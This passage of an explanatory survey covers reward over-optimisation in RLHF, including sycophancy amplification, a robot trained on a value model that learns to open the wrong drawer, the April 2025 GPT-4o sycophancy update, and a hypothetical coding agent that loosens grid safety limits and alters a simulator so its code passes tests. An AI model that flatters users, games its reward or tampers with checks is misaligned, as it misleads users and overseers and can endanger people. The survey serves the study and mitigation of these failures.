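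The table also suggests how far to let a policy move. With 600 comparisons and p = 1, moving beyond 7.1 nats can't raise the ceiling. A developer with more data can let the policy move further, but each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. In practice nobody knows p, so the formula is more useful for judging how the limit should grow with the number of comparisons than for setting the limit.

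The simplified model treats the values of different replies as unrelated, so learning that one reply is kind gives no information about a similar one. Real value models are useful because they generalise from one reply to another, and p captures this only crudely. In the simplified model, the bound also never falls as K rises. Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this bound by using a score that equals each reply's expected true value given the comparisons, so a reply that nobody has compared gets an average score. Optimising that score too hard would waste effort but would not lower the true value. A neural network may instead give an unfamiliar reply a very high score, and then the true value can fall.

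#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from users of Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and had a small language model write 600 replies to each. The gold model judged the replies in pairs, producing 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all. They fitted value models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 drafts per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score reached by the drafts each value model chose.

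If the theory is right, that peak should rise linearly with √(ln M). For the smallest value model, a linear fit to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This is good evidence that returns diminish very quickly as M grows.

It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because the curves for ln M and its square root have almost the same shape over this range of M. A line based on ln M accounted for 99.0%. When the researchers added noise that made about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's real preference, ln M fitted the smallest model slightly better than its square root did (95.4% against 95.1%). The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger models with noise-free labels. The researchers also chose the slope and height of each line to fit the results, so they tested the shape of the curve but not the predicted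 37%.

They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, starting from only two prompts. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. A developer with a fixed budget would want to know which of the two helps more.

Aouad and colleagues used no human labels in this study and trained no policy. Besides best-of-n, they imitated ideal training by giving more weight to the high-scoring replies among the same 8,192 drafts. Every reply therefore came from the reference policy, and selection moved the distribution of replies at most about 8 nats from it. A trained policy can go much further and write things the reference policy would almost never produce. They leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

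### How a taste for agreement grows

The curves average over every kind of mistake, so they don't show what a policy does more often as its true value falls. One well-documented example is sycophancy, in which the policy flatters users by telling them what they already believe or want to hear. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes sycophancy with padding, because both are surface traits that go with high scores and are easier to produce than a better answer.

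*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a policy. It defines sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief the user has expressed or implied.

Suppose a user writes, "Antibiotics always clear up my flu. Can I finish last winter's packet?" One reply agrees, and the other explains that antibiotics don't work against viruses. Sixty per cent of raters prefer the reply that agrees, perhaps because it sounds more supportive or because they share the user's belief. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing reply then scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the correction.

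Now a developer optimises a policy against this score. The best policy under the standard objective multiplies the original odds of agreeing by exp(0.41/τ). If the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, this happens:

| Strength of the penalty (τ) | Share of replies that agree |
| --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

Forty per cent of raters preferred the correction, but with τ = 0.1 only 6% of users would see it. Best-of-n has the same effect, and with 16 drafts the system agrees with the user 97% of the time.

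Whether optimisation raises or lowers agreement depends on which reply scores higher. If 60% of raters had preferred the correction, the same optimisation with τ = 0.1 would have cut agreement from 20% to 0.4%. The size of the change also depends on the reference policy. When the agreeing reply scores higher, agreement would rise to about 5% if the reference policy agreed once in a thousand times, and would stay at zero if it never agreed.

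#### When there are many possible replies

Real policies can agree or disagree in many ways, some much better than others. Shapira and colleagues prove that slight optimisation makes agreement more common if agreeing replies have a higher average score than corrections. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and the value model has unlimited data, the difference between these averages equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction.

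The average log-odds can favour correction even when raters choose agreement in most pairs. If nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time, raters choose agreement in 54% of all such pairs. But the average log-odds of agreement winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so slight optimisation would make agreement less common. How often raters side with the user is therefore not enough to predict what training will do.

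The effect of stronger optimisation depends on the highest-scoring replies of each kind. Suppose that corrections always score 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth is charming enough to score 5. Agreeing replies average only 0.5, so slight optimisation favours corrections. With τ = 1, however, the policy gives each reply a weight of exp(score), which is 2.7 for a correction and averages 15.7 for an agreeing reply, so agreeing replies become more common. A developer who tested the policy early in training would see it improve and might conclude that the score was safe.

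#### Testing the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues tested how often value models favour agreement, using factual questions with a user's mistaken opinion added. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In others, the user challenged the chatbot's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each question, they had a language model write 64 replies endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored all the replies with publicly available value models.

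The agreeing replies had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions, and on a slightly larger share when the user challenged the chatbot's answer. Corrections scored higher on most questions, so these value models did not generally score falsehoods higher. But a policy answers each question separately, so a good average across questions doesn't help a user whose question is one where agreement scores higher.

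The researchers then applied best-of-n to replies written without any instruction to agree or disagree. More drafts led to more agreement on questions where the value model scored agreement higher, and to more corrections on the rest. A policy trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than it had before that training.

These tests cover only how the score affects behaviour. The researchers didn't collect human judgements or examine those behind the public value models, so their account of how raters affect the score rests on the proofs, which assume unlimited data. They cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer replies matching the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

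Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the replies, since people with a mistaken belief tend to like replies that express it. They haven't tested this. If they are right, it matters for datasets such as PRISM, in which participants rated replies to their own messages, and even more for a company that learns from its users' reactions.

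#### Progress and damage at the same time

Training a policy on a value model's scores can make it succeed more often while also making one kind of failure more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a value model that judges camera images. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%. The share of attempts in which it failed and opened the drawer above instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the researchers rewarded the robot for actually completing the task, its success rate rose by 13.9 points, and how often it opened the wrong drawer hardly changed.

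Opening the wrong drawer could become more common even if Robometer scored it below opening the right one. Most of the robot's failures achieved almost nothing and scored very low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored well above them, so training replaced the useless attempts with both successes and convincing mistakes. Similarly, if most of a chatbot's alternatives to a flattering reply are rambling or useless, training could make flattery more common even if the value model scored an honest, well-written correction higher.

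The result also held on a real robot arm. In 120 trials with policies trained on Robometer's scores, the arm opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 8.3% before training. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so training would have looked like an improvement to anyone who tracked only the success rate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with ChatGPT after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the updated model praised and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case reported by Bloomberg, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder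 asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the chatbot receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

#### What changed in training

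OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to its training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

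This can happen without any signal getting worse. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point higher than an agreeing reply, and the thumbs-up signal scores the agreeing reply 2 points higher.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on thumbs-up signal | Advantage of the correction | Share of corrections (τ = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 98% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 12% |

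The last column is calculated for a reference policy that gives each reply half the time. A moderate change in the weights reverses which reply scores higher, and optimisation turns that small reversal into a large change in the chatbot's behaviour. Developers who test each new signal at a low weight wouldn't anticipate this.

Thumbs-up data also come from users rating replies to their own messages, and Shapira and colleagues would expect these users to be the most biased judges. They press the button right after reading, when a pleasant answer still seems like a good one. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

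OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. It has not published the weights, the size of the shift, or an experiment removing one change at a time. It says that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. The account fits the mechanism well, but outsiders can't check how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up signal.

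#### What the tests missed

OpenAI put the update through its normal checks. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on harm caused by malicious users, rather than on a chatbot agreeing too readily with ordinary users.

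OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new model seemed to like it, but this was poor evidence that it had improved. The tests relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they shared the weakness of the new reward signal. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test based on the same ratings.

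The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talked to the model at length before its release and said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good evaluation results and satisfied users, and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said that in future it would let such concerns block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

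## Why good test accuracy does not guarantee good behaviour

The GPT-4o update and the score behind the feeding robot both did well in tests. Several mathematical results show when a score can pass its tests and still lead to bad behaviour. These results all rest on assumptions, only some of which a developer can check.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four variants, which can occur together:

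- Regressional: picking the highest score also picks lucky errors, so the winner is usually not as good as its score.
- Extremal: the score tracks the true value in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones, as with the spoon that kept earning reward behind the patient's head.
- Causal: a feature goes with good replies without making them good, so adding more of it doesn't help. Padding a reply because raters' favourites tended to be long is an example.
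- Adversarial: somebody with different aims learns how the measure works and exploits it, as a seller might write product descriptions to please a shopping assistant's value model.

### Noise alone doesn't make things worse

The regressional variant is the easiest to work out. Suppose a reply's score U is its true value V plus an error X. Both are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, and they are independent, so knowing one tells us nothing about the other. Among replies with a score of u, the average of V and the average of X must add up to u. Since V and X have the same distribution, neither contributes more than the other, and

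average true value of replies with score u = u/2

Half of any gain in the score is therefore noise. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts is 3.55σ above the mean in score but only 1.77σ above it in true value. With 10,000 drafts, these figures rise to 5.45σ and 2.72σ. If the error has nine times the variance of the true value, only a tenth of the gain in score is a gain in true value.

If a reward model's errors are normally distributed and independent of the true value, the true value keeps rising on average as the score rises, however large the errors are. Such errors make optimization less efficient, but they can't cause the declines in true value that Gao and colleagues measured.

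A developer can partly check the independence assumption by collecting new human ratings of replies at several score levels. If the ratings level off or fall at high scores, the simple model is wrong. Even if they keep rising, the check covers only the sampled scores, and optimisation may go beyond them.

### A rare reply that takes over

Suppose a chatbot has two possible replies to a question, a good one with a true value of 1 and a bad one with a true value of 0. It writes the good one 99.9% of the time. The learned score is 1 for the good reply, which is correct, but 2 for the bad one.

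On replies from the reference policy, the average error is only 0.002. If developers draw pairs at random, about one pair in 500 contains both replies, so a test with 1,000 pairs would include about two that could reveal the mistake. Under the standard objective with a KL penalty of strength τ, the best policy behaves as follows:

| Strength of the penalty (τ) | Share of bad replies | Average score | Average true value |
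| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 1.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 1.96 | 0.04 |

The true value never rises here because the reference policy was already nearly perfect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example of a chatbot with three possible replies. The true value of each reply is the probability that it is acceptable. The score gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward.

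| Reply | Share under the reference policy | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score ranks A above B, which is correct, and wrongly ranks C above both. Because C is rare, the score still gets about 92% of randomly drawn pairs of different replies right. Gans calculates that average acceptability starts at 0.743 and ends at 0.4 when the penalty becomes negligible. The same formula gives the values in between:

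| Strength of the penalty (τ) | A | B | C | Average acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.55 |

This reproduces the rise and fall of the measured curves. Weak optimisation mostly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. Once B is gone, the only way to raise the score further is to replace A with C.

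Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare replies that the model scores too highly. A developer would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand reply at least once. It is more efficient to run a test that optimises replies for the model's score, then have people judge the highest-scoring ones.

### What a low average error guarantees

Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2025) study this problem in general in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a policy by its regret, which here means how far it falls short of the best policy, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. A regret of 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible.

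They call a data distribution safe if every score with a low enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. If every possible case has some chance of appearing in the data, such an error level always exists. For a chatbot that writes one reply to one prompt, with no KL penalty, it is enough that

average error < (probability of the rarest reply in the data) × (regret limit) / √2

The error is measured as a fraction of the range of true values. For the two replies above, keeping regret below 1 requires an average error below 0.0007. This bound is close to exact, since an average error of 0.001 can raise the bad reply's score to the good one's.

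The guarantee is of little use for a language model, which can write so many different replies that the rarest have a probability close to zero. No amount of testing would show that the average error was small enough for the guarantee to apply.

If developers instead set a maximum acceptable error, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if some bad policy's behaviour makes up a smaller share of the data than that error. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot asked how to build a bomb. Raters penalise ordinary harmful answers, but the data will contain hardly any harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. A value model could overrate those answers with almost no effect on its average error.

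Adding answers in one harmful style to the data helps with that style but may leave others uncovered. If there are more than 100 harmful styles that don't overlap, at least one must make up less than 1% of any dataset. No dataset is then safe when the accepted error is 1%, because the model could misjudge every answer in that style and still pass the test.

#### What the KL penalty changes

Under the KL penalty, a rarer reply needs a larger score lead before the policy will favour it, but the required lead grows slowly. A reply with original probability p must outscore the alternatives by roughly τ × ln(1/p) for the policy to write it half the time. With τ = 0.1, that lead is 0.69 for a one-in-a-thousand reply and 2.07 for a one-in-a-billion reply. The required lead triples between these two cases, while the effect of the scoring mistake on the average error becomes over 500,000 times smaller.

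Fluri and colleagues prove that RLHF with a KL penalty can still have high regret if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives a low enough probability to some bad reply. They also show that if the data cover every case and the error is small enough, the penalised policy will do better than the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already the best choice under the penalty.

These are worst-case results. An unsafe distribution permits a disastrous value model, but training might never produce one. Fluri and colleagues point out that deep learning often does better than its worst case and describe their results as weak evidence that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. That seems right, since the proofs don't establish how likely a real network is to overrate the emoji answers.

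### Coverage of the replies that matter

Average error on the data is less important than error on the replies the optimised policy writes. The two are related by

error under the new policy ≤ C × error on the data

where C is the largest ratio between a reply's new probability and its probability in the data. In the two-reply example with τ = 0.1, the bad reply becomes 957 times as likely, so the error grows from 0.002 to 1.91.

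Data have good coverage of a policy if this ratio is small. If a policy maximises the learned score, its true value can fall below another policy's by at most the sum of the errors under the two policies. The data therefore need to cover both the policy that training produces and a good policy to compare it with. Pessimistic methods lower the scores of poorly covered replies, which is meant to relax the need to cover the trained policy.

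If the comparisons came from the reference policy, developers can check coverage fairly directly by sampling replies from the new policy and calculating how much more likely each has become. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a typical reply is about 22,000 times as likely as before. Test accuracy on the old replies is then weak evidence of accuracy on the new ones. Even when the divergence is low, a few rare replies may have become far more likely.

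Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, account for this problem in training by giving more weight to high-scoring examples. They prove that, in a simplified setting, only some penalty strengths work well. A weaker penalty raises the potential gain but amplifies learning errors exponentially. The range of workable penalties shrinks when the weights come from an imperfect earlier value model, as they would have to in practice.

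Higuchi and colleagues assume normally distributed inputs, a true value that depends on a single hidden direction, and noisy ratings instead of comparisons. They say that earlier guarantees based on coverage mostly assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Neither set of assumptions describes a value model that learns its own features from language.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The size of financial gains and losses is a familiar example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors are heavy-tailed, even keeping the KL divergence tiny doesn't prevent failure.

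A policy can raise its average score by very rarely writing replies with enormous scores. Suppose the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, with a probability of 1/t³ of exceeding t. A new policy writes replies scoring above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 15 however large t is, because the replies become rarer as fast as their scores grow. If the reference policy's scores are light-tailed instead, with a probability of e^(−t) of exceeding t, the same change raises the average by about 10.

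| Threshold (t) | How often the new policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero, and we can raise the average score as far as we like by using a larger multiple of 1/t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true values are light-tailed, the gain in true value also shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The score can therefore rise without limit while the replies get no better.

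Choosing only replies that score above a threshold has the same weakness. Under slightly stronger conditions, including independent errors, the average true value of the chosen replies returns to that of an ordinary reply as the threshold rises. The earlier symmetry argument no longer applies because the error now has a heavier tail than the true value, so errors cause nearly all the extreme scores.

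If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and true values have no upper limit, the true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

#### Do real value models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open value models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on chatbot text looked roughly normally distributed. The shape of the distribution of Starling's scores on random text was ambiguous.

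In a search for text that Starling would overrate, the highest-scoring text received 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so unlikely that writing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This text was therefore useless for the trick in the table.

The evidence is reassuring but limited. The tests covered only two older models, which don't represent today's value models, and there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, far too many to search. The tests also measured the models' scores rather than the errors in those scores, though light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. Any developer can repeat the tests with little compute.

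A developer can also rule out this failure by capping the score, but that wouldn't have helped in the two-reply example, where no score was above 2. Capping can also distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

#### When errors depend on the true value

If real value models have light tails, something else must explain over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on true value. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every true value, so the score isn't biased towards good or bad replies.

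True values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for replies with a true value above 1 or below −1, but for those in between it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. For every reply that is truly worth more than 5, about 19,000 mediocre replies score above 5 by mistake. However high the threshold, the average true value of the chosen replies stays below 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1.)

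Developers can check whether the model's errors are more spread out at some levels of human approval than at others. They would need several ratings of each reply to separate errors in the model's scores from disagreement among raters.

### The 2026 catastrophe theorem

The results so far concern scores that are wrong for particular replies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information about human preferences a score must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it.

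In this setup, the agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. The score is "consequentialist", which here means that it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes the score before the agent learns about the environment.

In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid and earns a higher score for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A less capable agent could not do either. Marklund and colleagues stress that an incompetent agent is usually harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over.

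Their theorem gives a minimum amount of information for acceptable performance:

bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is the attainability of the easiest outcome to bring about, where attainability is the probability that a fully informed agent aiming for an outcome would succeed, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coin tosses. One coin's chance of heads is the lowest acceptable performance, and the other's is the performance expected from maximising a score unrelated to human preferences, plus half its standard deviation.

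The division by p arises because a score that identifies one excellent outcome is no use if the agent can't reach that outcome. The agent will pick whichever reachable outcome scores highest, so the score has to be accurate for many outcomes.

Suppose the lowest acceptable performance is 0.5 and the other coin's chance of heads is 0.01, so D is 2.3 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the score needs at least 2.3 million bits. If the limit is one in a billion, it needs at least 2.3 billion. Each comparison gives at most one bit, so the 26 million pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2 could be enough in the first case but not in the second.

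#### The assumption about generalisation

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. No real value model works like this. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes, assuming that the agent generalises perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the bound can be just as large, because a whole group may be as hard to reach as a single outcome in it.

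That argument is weak for broad groups of outcomes. An agent would find it almost impossible to bring about an exact sequence of events on the grid over the next year, but a capable one may easily achieve "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt". If people's values depend mostly on broad features like these, p is large and the bound is small. A developer can test how well a value model generalises to new situations, except for outcomes that only a much more capable agent could produce.

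#### Outputs and outcomes

Most value models score a reply, not what happens after someone reads it. If we treat the reply to one prompt as the outcome, the policy can reach any outcome by writing that reply, so p is 1 and the bound falls to D. Across many prompts the bound grows again, because a high score requires a good reply to each one. How much it grows depends on how well the model generalises from one prompt to another.

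The theorem is therefore more relevant to an agent rewarded for the results of long projects than to a chatbot rewarded for single replies. Marklund and colleagues' claim that their results apply to any objective from modern industrial training seems too broad. They acknowledge that a system trained for a limited time and then deployed with fixed parameters isn't explicitly maximising such an objective, and they leave open whether it is safe. The theorem also doesn't cover objectives that people keep correcting while the agent works.

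There is also a more hopeful theorem, called "Goldilocks' Law". However little information the designer can supply, some score and some limited amount of optimisation will improve on the best policy chosen without any information, provided that some of the policies that look equally good without information turn out better than others. The theorem resembles the peak in the measured curves, but it doesn't show how to find the right amount of optimisation.

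#### What counts as a catastrophe

You can't tell from a system's regret alone whether it is disappointing or disastrous. Suppose the best possible result is worth 100, the worst is worth −100, and not using the agent is worth 40. An agent that achieves 50 has a regret of 0.25 and is still better than no agent, while one that achieves 30 has a regret of 0.35 and is worse than no agent.

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose two other reference points. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of events unrelated to human preferences, and it is usually much lower because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. A robot that knocks over a vase produces a result slightly below the baseline. The closer an agent's result is to the orthogonal value,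 the more catastrophic it is.

A developer can often estimate the baseline by running part of the work without the agent and comparing the results. Nobody can measure the orthogonal value that way, so it is more useful for stating theorems than for testing systems.

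## Limiting the damage when the score is wrong

Developers can't correct a score's mistakes in advance because they don't know where the mistakes are. But they can limit how far training changes a policy to raise its score, and they can make the score harder to exploit. Most teams begin by limiting the policy, since the standard training objective already does this.

### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

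Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty achieved little more than stopping training earlier would have, so a developer who sets its strength is partly deciding when to stop. PPO, the algorithm most often used for RLHF, also limits the size of each update, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that PPO measures each change from the previous version of the policy. Many small updates can therefore still take the policy far from the reference policy.

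The KL divergence is lenient towards rare replies that become common, because it averages the logarithms of the probability ratios. A reply that becomes 1,000 times as likely contributes only ln 1,000, or 6.9. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ² = average of (new probability / old probability) − 1

The average is over the new policy's replies, so the same reply now contributes 999. This difference matters when a score's errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, a policy could raise its average score by 15 with almost no KL divergence by writing replies that score above a very high threshold t with probability 10/t. That policy's chi-squared divergence is about 100t, so the penalty grows as the threshold rises.

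In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give a theoretical reason to prefer the chi-squared penalty. They start from the premise that designers choose a score because it correlates with the true value in ordinary cases. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic and are scored on the average speed of all vehicles. When people drive normally, higher speeds correlate with shorter journeys. But the cars can raise the average further by blocking the on-ramps, which keeps the motorway clear but leaves drivers stuck on the ramps.

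Let r be the correlation between the score and the true value under the reference policy. If r is positive, then

gain in true value ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where each gain is measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. A developer can therefore maximise the average score minus λ√χ², with λ equal to the score's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The better the score tracks the true value, the weaker the penalty needs to be.

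In Gans's example, a chatbot with three possible replies mostly writes A (acceptability 0.9) and B (0.6). About 2% of the time it writes C, which has the lowest acceptability (0.4) and the highest score. The correlation is 0.88 and λ is 0.034. The best policy under this penalty writes A 95% of the time and C 5%, for an average acceptability of 0.87, above the theorem's guaranteed minimum of 0.83. With a KL penalty of any strength, the average is at most 0.86.

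The formula's weak point is r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true values. Developers would have to estimate it from human ratings of a sample of replies. A sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no C. The score would then match acceptability perfectly on the sample, so the estimate of r would be 1. The formula would set the penalty to zero, and the policy would write only C.

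#### Penalising actions or situations

For a chatbot that writes one reply, comparing the probabilities of replies is enough. An agent that acts many times can stay close to the reference policy at every step and still end up in a very different state. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a simulated insulin pump whose score gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost normal dose by dose, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

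They therefore also penalised differences in how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. They estimated this divergence from the output of a separate network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, because the frequencies are hard to calculate directly. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. For the chatbot, a larger value model supplied the true reward.

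| Training | Chatbot | Insulin pump (thousands) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL, actions only | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared, actions only | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| Chi-squared, situations and actions | – | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | – | −43.4 |

Each penalty prevented the chatbot's collapse. The difference between them is smaller than the spread among the KL runs (a standard deviation of 0.27), so the experiment is weak evidence for chi-squared in ordinary RLHF. It is much stronger evidence that long tasks need a penalty on situations, because penalising only actions with the pump left the patient no better off than the reference policy did.

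These results are also optimistic, because the researchers reported the strength of each kind of penalty that gave the best true reward. A developer who could measure the true reward that easily would train on it directly. Staying close to the reference policy can also prevent most of the possible improvement. In a simulation of pandemic policy, the best penalised method improved the true reward from −12.26 to −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65.

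### Several value models instead of one

A penalty on distance from the reference policy applies to every departure, including those that make replies better. An ensemble, a set of value models that score the same reply, can show which departures are risky. If the models agree on familiar replies but disagree on a new one, at least one of them must be wrong about the new one.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two are pessimistic because disagreement between the models lowers the combined score.

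Suppose three value models score two replies to the son whose father has dementia. Reply B is the considerate one from before. Reply C offers the same comfort but cites a study that doesn't exist.

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

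The mean picks C because Model 1 overrates it so badly. The minimum picks B, as does the mean with a variance penalty.

Now suppose that all three models learned from raters who had no time to check sources and who liked confident references to research:

| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
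| C | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.80 | 2.6 | 2.79 |

Every rule picks the invented study. The models agree closely, so the ensemble gives no sign that anything is wrong, and adding more models trained on the same labels wouldn't help.

Like the worst-off rule for groups, the minimum depends on the level of the scores, which comparisons don't determine. If we subtract 3 from both of Model 1's scores in the first table, its scores become the lowest for both replies, −1.8 for B and 0 for C, so C has the higher minimum and is chosen. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

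#### How much ensembles help

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and trained five small value models on its choices. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With best-of-n, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average for a single value model. The two pessimistic rules showed no over-optimisation with as many as 12,500 drafts, but taking the mean did lead to it when the labels were noisy.

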